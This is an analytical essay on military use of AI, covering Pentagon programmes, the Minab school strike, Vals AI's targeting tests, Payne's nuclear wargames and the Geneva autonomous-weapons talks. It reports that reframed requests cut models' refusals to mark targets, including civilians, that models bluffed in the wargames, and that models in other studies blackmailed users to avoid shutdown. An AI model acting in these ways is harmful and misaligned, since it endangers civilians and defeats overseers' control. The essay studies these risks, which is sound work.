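The analyst was doing roughly what the Pentagon had been encouraging its staff to do. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth released an Artificial Intelligence Acceleration Strategy to make the American military an "AI-first" force. According to the memo announcing it, the department's three million troops and civilian employees would get direct access to the best American AI models, even for classified work. Officials told CNN that the United States must not fall behind China or another adversary.

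Adversaries are using these tools too. According to Schuler, Anthropic said in September 2026 that it had disrupted an Iran-linked actor who was using its Claude models to track American naval forces from public information and compile targeting material. The actor also had Claude research weaknesses in ships' satellite terminals and industrial control systems. The analyst at Special Operations Command, by contrast, was using a chatbot for a legitimate purpose.

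GenAI.mil and Agent Network are part of this push to spread AI through the armed forces. The Maven Smart System, Palantir's targeting software, is already in use. The three differ in what the AI does and how clearly the human's role is defined.

| System | What the AI does | What a person must approve |
|---|---|---|
| GenAI.mil | Researches questions, formats documents, analyses video and images | No common rule for checking answers; staff should use "appropriate judgment" |
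| Maven Smart System | Suggests targets and produces coordinates | The strike, for which a commander is responsible |
| Agent Network | Should support battle management, from planning a campaign to "kill chain execution" | Lethal decisions, according to Hegseth; the other steps are unclear |

GenAI.mil opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini models, and the Pentagon has since added Grok and a version of ChatGPT, according to Savage Minds' *Perilous Surrender*. More than 1.3 million people used it in its first five months. Hale (2026) reports in *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports* that the number was 1.5 million by June 2026, about half the workforce.

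These figures count everyone who has tried the platform, so they are weak evidence of how much people depend on it. Users entered tens of millions of prompts in the first five months, or between about 15 and 75 each, so many must use it only occasionally. But even a very low rate of serious errors matters at this scale. If one prompt in a million had led to a false report that somebody acted on, there would have been dozens of such reports in those five months.

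The Pentagon also sends specialists to build AI agents alongside military units. Captain Ryan Hetrick, who leads its GenAI Task Force, said in November 2026 that an agent built with soldiers of the 101st Airborne Division had cut a cybersecurity task from 100 hours to 15. Another agent, for officials protecting the football World Cup, cut the time needed to produce a report from about 20 minutes to 90 seconds. According to MeriTalk, this gave the officials more time to coordinate their response. They could also have used the time to check the report, and a military that wants both speed and accuracy would have to require such checks.

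Agent Network could give AI the most access to weapons. Its agents will have influence through people, like the chatbot in the ship episode, if they only suggest plans to staff officers, but they will have granted access if they can send orders to weapons. The published descriptions are broad enough to cover both.

Under the Pentagon's principles, military AI should be traceable, reliable and governable, and people should exercise appropriate judgement over its use. But several officials told CNN that different parts of the government use different tools under different safety standards, with no single standard for verifying what the tools produce. If the report on the Chinese ship had been traceable in practice, its readers would have known from the start which claims came from a chatbot.

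### "Humans make decisions"

Hegseth has defended the military's use of AI before the Senate Armed Services Committee. "We follow the law and humans make decisions," he told the senators. "AI is not making lethal decisions."

This may well be true, but it would also have been true if American troops had boarded the Chinese ship. People decided to intercept it and sent the aircraft, but they acted on a false belief that came from a chatbot.

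According to CNN, the law Hegseth referred to makes commanders responsible for lethal targeting decisions and their consequences, but sets no explicit limits on where in the kill chain the military can use AI. Legal experts told the network that the speed of AI-assisted decisions raises new questions about when, and how often, a human needs to be involved. In CNN's story on the ship, a person familiar with current policies said that AI was playing a growing part in targeting, and that there was "no real guidance" on how a human in the loop would prevent civilian deaths or attacks on friendly troops.

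A commander who is fully responsible for a strike has a reason to be careful, but he may still have no practical way to tell that the polished report and list of coordinates he received are wrong.

### The strike on the school in Minab

At the end of February 2026, in the opening attacks of the war with Iran, an American missile hit an elementary school in Minab, in the south-east of the country. The strike killed more than 150 people, according to *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026). An estimated 120 of them were children.

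Critics quickly blamed AI, which was understandable because the military was using it to select targets on a large scale, reportedly for the first time. Anthropic's Claude was running inside Maven, and The Decoder reports that it suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Air Force Times, citing the Washington Post, reports instead that the software generated hundreds of coordinates and helped the United States hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. That averages about one target every 86 seconds. This isn't how long anyone spent on each target, because many people were working at once and may have prepared some of the strikes well in advance. But it does suggest they had less time for each target than the Kabul strike cell had for one car.

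However, none of this shows that AI chose the school. The best-documented explanation is an old mistake in the military's records. The United States had classified the building as an Iranian naval facility, and it later became a school. An analyst noticed changes at the site in 2019 and recorded them in a digital intelligence tool, according to the Los Angeles Times. But the tool was not linked to the official database the military uses to develop targets, so the warning never reached it.

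Other reporting fits this account. People briefed on preliminary findings told CNN that Central Command had created the coordinates from outdated intelligence supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency. Former military officials and people familiar with the bombing campaign told Albergotti that humans were to blame. These sources are also anonymous, and some may have wanted to protect the military's AI programmes. But the outdated intelligence would explain the strike even if no AI had made an error.

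| Claim about Minab | Evidence |
|---|---|
| An American missile hit a school | Several news organisations report this as fact |
| The military relied on outdated intelligence | Preliminary findings, described by unnamed sources |
| An analyst had flagged changes at the site in 2019 | Reporting by the Los Angeles Times |
| The military was using Claude and Maven to find targets in Iran | Reported by several outlets |
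| AI picked the school as a target | Alleged by critics, with no public proof |
| A person checked the target before the strike | Unknown; those who asked were still waiting for an official answer |

AI could have contributed even if it did not pick the school. If Maven drew on the official database, it would have treated the site as a naval facility. If it lengthened the list of targets, the staff would have had less time to question each one. Both are plausible, but neither is established.

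The failures at Minab and with the Chinese ship were nearly opposite. With the ship, an AI added a false claim, and officials caught it by going back to the original intelligence. At Minab, the original record was itself out of date, so an officer who checked the target against it would have found that everything matched. Checking recent images of the building might have saved the school, and so might linking the analyst's tool to the database. An AI that compared old notes with the target list might even have found the warning. Leaving military systems unconnected can kill people, although connecting them gives intruders more to reach.

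### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic, whose model Claude was inside Maven, was also in a dispute with the Pentagon over how the military could use the model. Anthropic would not allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or in lethal autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted to use any AI it bought for any lawful purpose. Because the law sets few explicit limits on AI in the kill chain, those terms would have left most decisions about how to use AI there to the Pentagon.

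According to *AI on the battlefield* (Desmarais, 2026), the Pentagon cancelled Anthropic's contract and turned to OpenAI. The Pentagon also designated Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" and ordered its products out of national security systems. President Trump declared that the federal government would stop using them. Within hours, he launched the air attack on Iran with the help of Anthropic's tools, according to The Wall Street Journal's *U.S. Strikes in Middle East Use Anthropic, Hours After Trump Ban* (2026).

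Nobody could have replaced a model throughout the military in a few hours, so this was not necessarily defiance of the order. But it suggests that switching off an AI as soon as it misbehaves may be hard. Once officers depend on a model to plan strikes, removing it during a war means either fighting without it or installing a substitute they have had little time to test.

The legal outcome is still unclear. Anthropic has challenged the ban, with what Savage Minds calls "mixed results". Engadget's *AI almost led the US military to start a war with China* says the company was "briefly banned", which implies the ban has ended, but does not say when or how. The Pentagon also has other suppliers. SpaceXAI reportedly agreed in February to let the military use Grok, and Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon agreed in May to offer it their AI technology.

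Anthropic's restrictions would probably not have prevented the episode with the Chinese ship, even if the analyst had been using Claude. Asking a chatbot about a foreign ship's cargo is not mass surveillance of Americans. The ban on autonomous weapons covers what a machine may do by itself, but here the chatbot only answered a question, and the boarding party was made up of people.

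## Tests of whether language models pick targets and escalate

If a customer breaks Anthropic's rule against autonomous weapons, the rule has an effect only if the model refuses, a filter blocks the request or somebody at Anthropic notices. *Frontier models have few guardrails around autonomous weapons* (November 2026), by Geby Jaff and Anthony Ozerov of Vals AI, measured how often 14 models from eight companies refused and how often filters blocked requests. Vals AI is a San Francisco firm that tests AI models for customers including parts of the US government. The study reports that the models usually complied and often marked civilians as targets.

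### Targets in drone and satellite images

For their first experiment, Jaff and Ozerov built a fictional battlefield in eastern Ukraine with soldiers, civilians, ambulances and military vehicles. They generated almost 200 views of it from attack, bomber and surveillance drones, and asked each model to draw boxes around the military targets.

Most models picked targets when plainly asked to. NDTV's *AI Models Now Pick Military Targets, Claude Among Most Willing* reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, marked at least one target in 79 per cent of responses. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 did so in 73 per cent and its Claude Opus 5.5 in 71 per cent. OpenAI's models mostly refused or returned empty lists.

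Opus 5.5 marked ambulances, medical staff and, in one scene, about 14 civilians as targets. Several models marked surrendering soldiers. Albeu's *Sistemet e inteligjencës artificiale do të godisnin shkollat, mjekët ndihmës dhe civilët* adds that some models did not treat journalists in press vests as protected. Press accounts give examples rather than rates, so they are poor evidence of how often any one model would mark a civilian.

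In the second experiment, a model only had to report whether it could see people in a drone's picture. If it said yes, it then received a picture of the same place after a strike. A rescue service might ask the first question, so the test was whether the model continued after seeing the result of the strike, and most did. Vals AI published some of the models' reasoning, in which Kimi K3.1 Pro noted people lying on the ground and then wrote, "Must not overthink safety."

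Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship, stopped after several steps. NDTV's *AI Models Regularly Misidentify Civilians As Military Targets In Tests* reports that by then Opus 5.5 had helped identify four adults and two small children for simulated strikes. Opus 5.5 wrote, "my answers appear to be serving as the confirmation step before strikes on people".

The third experiment used real satellite photographs of Minab, the Iranian city where an American missile had hit a school in February. The school stands beside a military compound, but a wall has separated them for years. The photographs were taken in 2024 and 2025, and one showed children on a playground. Claude Opus 5.5 marked the school as a military target in 69 per cent of responses, double the rate of any other company's model. This result is not evidence that Claude picked the school for the real strike.

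### Why the published percentages differ

Press accounts give several figures for Opus 5.5 because the experiments measured different things. The model marked something in the drone images 71 per cent of the time and in the satellite images 92 per cent of the time. The 69 per cent figure covers only the school.

Two unrelated comparisons both produced the figures 6 and 92 per cent. On the drone images, GPT-6 Astra went from 6 to 92 per cent when the researchers presented the request differently. On satellite images, with no such change, Anthropic's Opus 4.5 marked a target in 6 per cent of responses and its successor, Opus 5.5, in 92 per cent. CNews' *ИИ-модели OpenAI, Anthropic и Google при тестировании наводили дроны на скорую* (2026) gives the Anthropic figures without mentioning that they come from satellite images.

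Terrill (2026), in *AI models easily coaxed into identifying military targets, study finds*, reports that about half the models complied immediately, while CNews reports that all of them marked targets at least sometimes. Both can be right, because a model that marks something in 6 per cent of responses still complies sometimes.

Refusals fell sharply when the researchers made the same request sound harmless.

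| What the model marked | Model | Plain request | Request presented differently |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any target in drone images | GPT-6 Astra | 6% | 92% |
| Any target in drone images | GPT-6.1 Sol | 17% | 90% |
| Any target in drone images | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 36% | 82% |
| The school in satellite images | Claude Opus 5.5 | 69% | 72% |
| The school in satellite images | OpenAI's three models | 0% | Up to 41% |

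The change barely affected how often Opus 5.5 marked the school. IBTimes UK's *Claude's Terrifying Drone Warfare Weakness Revealed* reports counts of 22 and 23 out of 32 trials.

OpenAI's models scored zero for marking the school at least partly because they were refusing to answer, and they marked few targets of any kind. Once they started answering, they marked the school too. Their zero therefore does not show that they are better at recognising a school.

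The researchers got a similar result by changing how the images looked while keeping the details that matter for targeting. In one fixed sequence, this cut Opus 5.5's refusal rate from roughly 90 per cent to about 20 per cent. A model can't check who is asking or where a picture came from, so a refusal that depends on the user's description doesn't stop users who lie.

### What the developers said

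Vals AI sent its findings to Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceXAI on 1 November and held back publication for two weeks. CNews reports that one of the companies, which it does not name, called the problem among the most serious gaps in its safeguards.

Anthropic said the examples were "very clearly" against its rules and that it bans users who do such things. It called the results "not acceptable" and said it was building more safeguards, some of them begun before the study. It also said the test assessed image recognition, not Claude's competence in a real military operation. OpenAI said its rules prohibit this use of its public models and that it is working on safeguards that cover drones.

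Neither company disputed the main finding. Automatic filters blocked none of the requests, although both companies run such filters against requests about biological weapons and cyberattacks. This is a little surprising in Anthropic's case, because in September its *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026) had mentioned a new classifier, a filter of this kind, as one of the safety measures needed against such misuse. The filter may have screened for text about weapons rather than pictures from drones.

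The researchers want developers to block requests to find every military target in an image. I think this is reasonable, but it would also hinder journalists and human rights investigators who search satellite photographs for tanks.

Vals AI suggests that the jump from Opus 4.5 to Opus 5.5 came from Anthropic's January 2026 rewrite of the "constitution" that sets out how Claude should behave. The researchers say the new version drops the old one's emphasis on peacefulness. The timing fits, but Anthropic changed a lot between the two models, so this is only a guess. Over the same period, SpaceXAI's Grok fell from 44 per cent to 13 per cent.

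### How much the study matters for real weapons

Jaff and Ozerov did not measure whether the marked targets were correct, whether attacking them would be lawful, or how the models would perform in a weapon. UA.News' *Vals startup finds AI can be induced to label civilians as targets* reports that the models usually refused when asked outright to decide on a strike. The models are also too slow to guide an attack in real time and too large to run on a drone's computer.

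The researchers think the more immediate risk is bulk labelling. A small image model like the one on the Swedish test drone has to learn from pictures in which someone has already marked the vehicles. A commercial model could label thousands of hours of combat video as training data before any drone takes off. If it labelled ambulances as targets, the drone's own model could learn the same mistake.

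The study covered commercial models, and armies may get different ones. An army that chose to use AI for targeting would probably see refusals as a fault and ask the developer to remove them. Better refusals would therefore mostly hinder those without a military contract, such as armed groups or small drone workshops.

### Twenty-one simulated nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London gave language models far more to decide. He used GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash to play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers, loosely based on the Cold War. Newer models have since overtaken all three. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

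In every turn, a model did three things:

1. It assessed the situation, its own abilities and its opponent's credibility.
2. It predicted the opponent's next move and stated how confident it was.
3. It chose a public signal of what it intended and a private action, which did not have to match.

Both sides moved at once, so neither could see the other's move before choosing its own. They chose from 30 options, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war and described in words without numbers. To imitate accidents, the simulation occasionally replaced a chosen action with a more violent one and disclosed the change only to the side that had chosen the action.

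| Model | Nuclear signalling | Tactical nuclear use | Threat of strategic strikes | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Signalling means alerts and posturing without using a weapon. Each percentage is out of a model's 14 appearances, counting both sides when it played itself, so the 7 per cent is a single case. Models used tactical nuclear weapons in about three-quarters of all appearances (32 of 42).

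All-out war was rare, and only Gemini chose it deliberately, by the fourth turn of one game. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because of the accident rule, although its own choices had already been extreme.

GPT-5.2 seldom used nuclear weapons in games without a deadline, and it lost all four of those games against other models. When there was a deadline, it used them every time and won six games out of eight. In one game it was mostly restrained for 18 turns, then chose a wide nuclear campaign at the last moment, describing it as "strictly limited to military targets". The accident rule turned this into all-out war. Payne concedes that only particular scenarios had deadlines, so something else in those scenarios may have contributed to the difference.

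Claude's actions matched its signals 84 per cent of the time when little was at stake, but once the crisis turned nuclear it usually went further than it had signalled. In its written reasoning, it treated this as strategy. It also misread its opponents. One turn before a deadline, when it was close to winning, it took GPT-5.2's restraint for weakness, and GPT-5.2 then threatened a strategic strike and won.

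No model chose any of the eight concession options, even when it was losing. The furthest they backed down was to return to the starting position, which they did in 6.9 per cent of choices. Payne suggests that training may make models able to escalate but not to give in, or that they treat any concession as ruinous to their reputation.

The game's design may also explain the results. Every match ended with a winner, so compromise had no obvious reward. The rules asked for a public signal and a separate private action in every turn, which comes close to prompting the models to bluff, though Payne calls their deception spontaneous. A model's choice to launch also took effect directly, whereas a real order has to pass through officers with codes and keys.

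Payne had no human players to compare the models with. He writes that the rate of nuclear use is remarkably high by historical standards, which is true, but leaders in real crises risk their own cities, and players in a game don't, whether they are people or models. He does cite a 2024 study by Lamparth and colleagues that gave language models and national security experts the same US-China crisis scenario. The models were significantly more aggressive than the experts, and their behavior depended strongly on how the researchers described the scenario.

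### The first wargame studies

Another 2024 study did the most to establish the idea that AI models tend toward war. Researchers at Georgia Tech, Stanford and two other institutions had five models each run a fictional country. Most models escalated even when the scenario started without a conflict, and none showed a statistically significant tendency to de-escalate.

The most widely quoted line was "We have it! Let's use it," from a model explaining a nuclear attack. Semafor's *AI models consistently favor using nuclear weapons in war games* (2024) attributes it only to "one of the models". Salon's *Does AI want to nuke us?* (2024) indicates that it was GPT-4-Base, a raw version without the training that makes a model behave like an assistant. Salon also describes all five models as raw, but its list includes Llama-2-Chat and the ordinary GPT-4, which had that training.

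These models are now far out of date, so the study is mainly useful as history. Payne's results suggest that much newer models still escalate in games but no longer give offhand reasons for a nuclear strike.

### Compliance and propensity

When a model marks targets because a user asked it to, it shows compliance. Propensity is what a model tends to do unprompted when it could do something else. A misaligned AI is dangerous because of its propensities, and a very compliant model may have no inclination to seek weapons. Payne's games come closer to measuring propensity because the models could choose restraint. But he told them to play leaders with nuclear arsenals, so the games measure how they use weapons in a role, not whether they would try to get any.

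A well-known 2023 story about a simulated drone that killed its operator came from a thought experiment, so it does not supply the missing test. At a conference in London that May, Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, said the drone had orders to destroy missile sites. When its human operator interfered, he said, it killed the operator and cut the communications system. Many people, including reporters, believed him. Salon's *The military's big bet on artificial intelligence* (2023) explains that Hamilton soon clarified that nobody had ever run the simulation. He still called it a "plausible outcome", but the story is evidence only of what one officer worried about.

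Some researchers test what models do without being asked, but mostly in office settings. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, describe models that sabotaged code and helped with fraud while working as agents. They also recall earlier scenarios in which models blackmailed a user to avoid being shut down. Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, compares models acting as agents in a multi-turn simulated conflict to assess the legal and moral risk in how they choose targets. This gives a model more initiative than drawing boxes on a picture, but the conflict is still part of its assignment.

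To test whether a model would seek weapons for its own ends, researchers would have to give it an ordinary job, such as scheduling repairs for a drone unit, and a simulated route to the weapons that it did not need for the job. The model would also need a harmless way to finish the job, because otherwise the researchers would have forced its choice. They would then need a second version of the test in which weapons offered the model no advantage. If the model went for the weapons equally often in both versions, it was probably just exploring.

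The motive would still be hard to establish. Like the agents in AISI's hacking challenge, an agent might seize a drone only to finish its assigned task. If so, clearer instructions and tighter permissions might be enough to prevent it.

Such a test would also need many runs. If a model went for the weapons once in 1,000 runs, researchers who ran the test 100 times would miss this behaviour about nine times in ten. They would need about 3,000 runs for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once.

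All these studies can be criticized as artificial. Jaff and Ozerov partly addressed this by using real satellite photographs and adding real drone footage from Ukraine, on which Opus 5.5 gave targeting information without refusing. The criticism is weak for a study of compliance anyway, because a user with real footage can send the same request as a researcher, and the model has little basis for telling them apart.

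The objection is more serious for Payne's study, because a model that writes about bluffing an imaginary superpower may simply be imitating the many books on the subject. Payne answers that earlier work on AI in nuclear crises had to theorise about how models would reason, whereas a simulation lets researchers observe them, within obvious ethical limits. He accepts that simulation is useful for strategy only if researchers calibrate it against what they know of human reasoning. That is a fair defence of running the games, but it does not rule out imitation.

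An artificial test could overstate or understate a model's propensity to seize weapons. If the model treats the scenario as a likely test, it might seize the simulated weapons because the story seems to call for it, or leave them alone because it predicts that someone is watching. Researchers could look for signs of this in its written reasoning, but a model does not always write down what affects its answer.

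## The Geneva talks and national rules on human control of weapons

Governments can limit which weapons an AI controls and what people must do before one fires, even though tests on language models cannot establish how an AI would behave with real weapons. Diplomats in Geneva have discussed such limits for autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. This 1980 treaty has separate protocols on mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, and many countries want another on autonomous weapons.

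The convention's members hold a Review Conference every five years. The latest ended on 21 November 2026 without a decision to negotiate a protocol. Instead, a group of government experts will spend two years developing an "instrument", which could be anything from a binding protocol to a declaration. The group will also recommend whether the instrument should be binding, according to Anews.

### The dispute over "negotiate"

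Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed opening negotiations on rules to stop machines from killing without human control. According to Yeni Şafak's summary of a Swiss broadcast, the conference's president told reporters that some delegations objected to the word "negotiate". The substitute was "elaborate", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026).

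The word "elaborate" matters because some countries had worked on the text on the understanding that it was not a treaty. In September, Portugal's delegate told the experts, "we are not negotiating a treaty", and said this left more room for flexibility, according to a transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). A country that agrees to "elaborate" rules can help write them in detail and still refuse to be bound by them.

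Most members seem to want more than that. By August, over 70 states had said they were ready to negotiate on the experts' text. Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition of campaign groups, counted 66 of the convention's 128 members among them. In October, 163 states backed a UN resolution calling for negotiations. But the convention works by consensus, so a single member can block a decision.

The United States and Russia both opposed binding rules. Stanciuc (2026), in *'You cannot hold a machine accountable'*, reports that Russia blocked formal negotiations, and campaigners also blamed Russia for most of the obstruction during the final week. At a September meeting transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Russia's delegate had said that existing law already covers these weapons, that they could reduce harm to civilians, and that each state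 should decide how people control them. Turkey also rejected any step towards a binding treaty. China asked only for a "mutually acceptable" mandate.

Russia is right that existing law applies. Commanders must distinguish civilians from combatants and avoid disproportionate harm, whatever weapon they use. But the law does not specify how long a drone may search for targets on its own or how many it may attack, and countries can disagree about what these duties require.

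Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible. She acknowledged that Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted one concluded by the end of 2026. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) said states had missed an opportunity. Stop Killer Robots complained of a "watered-down mandate". It had joined Amnesty International and Human Rights Watch (2026) in asking for a one-year mandate to negotiate a protocol.

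The campaigners' disappointment is understandable, since the same countries can block a binding protocol in 2028. A non-binding text has better prospects. The experts adopted their text by consensus on 4 September 2026, the same day that *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* (Le Poidevin, 2026) reported diplomats' doubts that they would agree on anything.

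Countries that want a treaty could also write one outside the Geneva talks, as they did for anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008, but the United States and Russia joined neither. A researcher at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute argues in Transformer's *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons* that governments have options between a treaty and nothing, including political commitments.

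### What the draft would ban and regulate

The experts worked from a draft that they kept revising for the last two and a half years of their three-year mandate. GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) gives the December 2025 version, before the last round of changes.

| Subject | Draft of December 2025 |
|---|---|
| Definition | Weapons and other components, integrated into one system, that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator's intervention |
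| Prohibited uses | Attacks on civilians; systems that are inherently indiscriminate or cause unnecessary suffering; systems whose effects people cannot anticipate and limit as the law requires |
| Scale | Limits on the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks |
| Changes during a mission | The system cannot significantly change its mission parameters without human intervention |
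| Stopping the weapon | Timely deactivation, or a mechanism by which the weapon disables or destroys itself |
| People | A responsible chain of command, training, and measures against automation bias |

The prohibitions mostly restate existing law. The limits on scale and on changes during a mission are more specific, but the draft says only that states "should" take such measures.

The definition covers the Russian drones at Zaporizhzhia, because a weapon can count as autonomous even if a person has set the kind of target. In September the group's Dutch chair explained that the definition depends on what a system can do, regardless of what its makers designed it for. He distinguished a class of targets from which the weapon chooses from a particular formation that officers have identified. A weapon sent against such a formation seems to fall outside the definition, even if its software picks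 which vehicle to hit.

The chair also cut a paragraph on manufacturing, stockpiling and transferring unlawful autonomous weapons, because some delegations would not accept "shall", which sounds like treaty language, and he feared that "should" would weaken existing duties. Austria and Brazil regretted the cut, and Armenia said the text ought to address the risk that weapons end up in the wrong hands.

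In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC proposes two further restrictions. The first is a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, because a machine would have difficulty recognising someone who is wounded or surrendering. The second, which earlier versions of the draft had included, would limit the weapons to targeting objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and radars. A civilian bus that carries soldiers for a day may be a lawful target that day, but a weapon that still has it on its target list the next morning could kill ordinary passengers.

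### Hacked weapons, AI agents and unchecked advice

The December draft has no clause on intruders, and the chair mentioned none when he listed his main changes in September. Some of the draft's other clauses would still help. If a drone disables itself after an hour, for example, an intruder can control it for at most an hour, unless the intruder can reset the timer. But the clause on mission parameters restricts changes made "by the system", so it does not obviously cover changes made by an intruder. The draft also would not apply to a remotely piloted drone that could not choose its own targets, even if an intruder took it over.

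The draft is more useful against an AI agent with authority over many weapons. Its definition of a system allows for "one or more weapons", so it could include an agent and every drone the agent controls. Under the draft, the owners should then limit how many attacks the agent can make, and where, which would reduce the damage if the agent were misaligned. But the draft sets no numbers, and Turkey stated for the record that the clause on mission parameters allows a weapon to act on its own within limits that a person has already authorised. An army that set very broad limits at the start of a war could claim to comply.

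The definition excludes an AI that only gives advice, because a person selects the target. It would therefore have excluded the chatbot that misread the Chinese ship's cargo, and the measures against automation bias would not have applied, because they cover only autonomous weapons. Commanders would still have their ordinary legal duty to take feasible precautions before an attack.

This gap exists partly because the diplomats were trying to regulate a kind of weapon. It would be hard to write a weapons protocol that also governed every summary an officer reads.

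### American and British rules

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, deals with intruders more directly. The original 2012 version required designers to minimise failures that could lead to "loss of control of the system to unauthorized parties". The January 2023 revision requires cybersecurity and protection against tampering, and its definition of a failure includes enemy hacking, spoofing and supply-chain infiltration. Senior officials must also review most autonomous weapons before development begins and again before troops receive them.

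These requirements are sensible, but issuing them is not enough. The 2012 version was in force for most of the period covered by GAO's 2018 audit, and the weapons still did badly.

An agent that chose targets for several weapons would probably need the senior review. The directive requires such a system to stay within the time and area its commander intended, but it does not limit how many weapons one program can control. It also exempts cyber weapons, so the agents the Army wants to build under ECHOTRIBBLE would not need this review even if they chose their own targets.

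The directive's general standard is that commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive offers weak protection against bad advice because it does not apply to systems that are not weapons, such as a chatbot that writes intelligence reports.

The directive is also much easier to change than a treaty. It is internal policy, so the Pentagon's leaders can rewrite it, and the deputy secretary can waive the senior review when there is an urgent military need. Congress requires the department to report changes within 30 days but does not have to approve them.

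The 2022 policy of Britain's Ministry of Defence, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, is broader. It opposes weapons that operate without "meaningful and context-appropriate human involvement", although setting a weapon's limits in advance can count as involvement. Its ethical principles apply to military AI in general. They require systems to be secure, which includes protection against intrusion. They also require the relevant people to have an appropriate understanding of a system's output, which includes any advice it gives.

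By that standard, a British analyst who passed on a chatbot's claim without checking it would probably be at fault. But the ministry decides what is appropriate in each context and largely judges its own compliance. The policy therefore covers advice more broadly than the American directive does, but is vaguer about what anyone has to do before a weapon enters service.

### Whether anyone could verify the limits

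A country that accepts limits on its weapons will want to know whether its rivals are keeping to them. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, argue that diplomats can't solve this problem without technical experts. Both work at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, an American government laboratory, but the views are their own.

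Their main example is a Cold War nuclear treaty that banned one Soviet missile, the SS-20, but not the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Experts developed a detector that could distinguish the two by the neutrons their warheads gave off, without much disruption to the missile bases. Inspectors from both sides could trust the result because it was a physical measurement.

Nobody has a comparable instrument for AI. Researchers who study models' internals cannot yet prove to other experts what a model will do. Fujimoto and Benz add that a government might sign an agreement in good faith and then rely on a model that deceives its supervisors. A rival could not detect the deception, and the government itself might not be able to either.

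They want AI researchers to develop ways to inspect a model's code, training data and logs without revealing more than necessary, and to investigate whether countries could monitor the computing power used for military AI. In the meantime, governments could share information about their programmes to build confidence. Fujimoto and Benz also suggest that each country should insist that its adversaries keep people in control, since even a hostile officer may be safer than an autonomous system with no compassion.

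The case for involving these researchers is strong because somebody has to invent the tools, but it is less clear that the tools will work. Fujimoto and Benz present the link between computing power and military risk as a hypothesis, and it looks doubtful for small drones, which need very little computing power. Monitoring seems better suited to the large models that might one day direct a whole campaign.

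Fujimoto and Benz also take the objections seriously. Inspections can expose weaknesses to an enemy, and an intruder would learn a great deal from a weapon's source code. The treaty banning biological weapons has gone without formal verification for decades, partly because the research also has civilian uses and many private companies do it. Military AI is probably even harder to verify, since software is intangible and changes quickly. Trust between the nuclear powers is also low, and New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian warheads, expired in February 2026. Fujimoto and Benz reply that these obstacles make the risks more urgent, which is true, but that urgency does not make cheating easier to detect.

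A software update can also make a weapon autonomous. An inspector might confirm that a drone needs a pilot's approval to attack, and its owner could remove that requirement the next day without changing the hardware. The definition in the Geneva text does not obviously solve this problem. If "capable" includes what a drone could do after an update, the definition covers a large share of modern drones. If it doesn't, a country can comply until it needs an autonomous weapon and then update its drones. Turkey has said that the text should not require anyone to share source code or training data, which an inspector would most want to see.

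Physical evidence can still help, as the missing antennas on the Zaporizhzhia drones did. But an antenna would not have proved that a person was in control, because a drone can have a radio and still attack on its own. A country trying to hide a violation would presumably also encrypt its drones' target lists, which the Russians had not done.

Some limits are worth adopting even if rivals cheat. A safety pin that a soldier has to pull by hand protects an army from intruders and from its own faulty software, and so does a rule that someone must check an AI's claim against the original intelligence. Foreign inspectors don't have to verify either measure. But both take time, and an army that expects its enemy to fire within seconds will be tempted to do without them.

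## What access to weapons would add to a capable AI

When an army drops a slow check to keep up with its enemy, it also removes an obstacle to an AI using its weapons. How much this would help the AI depends on which weapons it could reach and what people would still have to do. The table compares the cases on these points, leaving out the Geneva talks, which are about rules for weapons.

| Case | Route of access | Weapons within reach | Steps left to people | Speed | Can people reverse it? |
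|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| American weapons in the Pentagon's tests | Intrusion | Various systems, mostly unnamed; no published test fired one | Usually arming and firing | An hour to get into one system | Usually, once they notice |
| The US Army's command network | Intrusion or granted access | Howitzers, drones and anything else that takes targets from the network | Approving the strike; loading and firing the gun | Seconds to minutes per target | A false entry, yes; a strike, no |
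| Drones in Ukraine | Granted access, or altered software | Every drone that runs the same program | Building, arming, placing and usually launching | Seconds to minutes after launch | Not if the drone has no link |
| Nuclear command | Mainly influence through people | The whole arsenal, through the president | The president's order, then the crews' codes and keys | Minutes | No |
| AI agents that break into networks | Intrusion | None in any public case | All of them | About 15 hours on the hardest test range | Yes, unless copies survive |
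| The report on the Chinese ship | Influence through people | Aircraft and a boarding party | Believing the report, ordering the operation, boarding | Hours | Yes, until the boarding |
| Language models that mark targets | Granted access | Whatever a user connects or trains | Connecting the model, or training a drone on its labels | Too slow to guide a strike live | Yes, before anyone acts on the labels |

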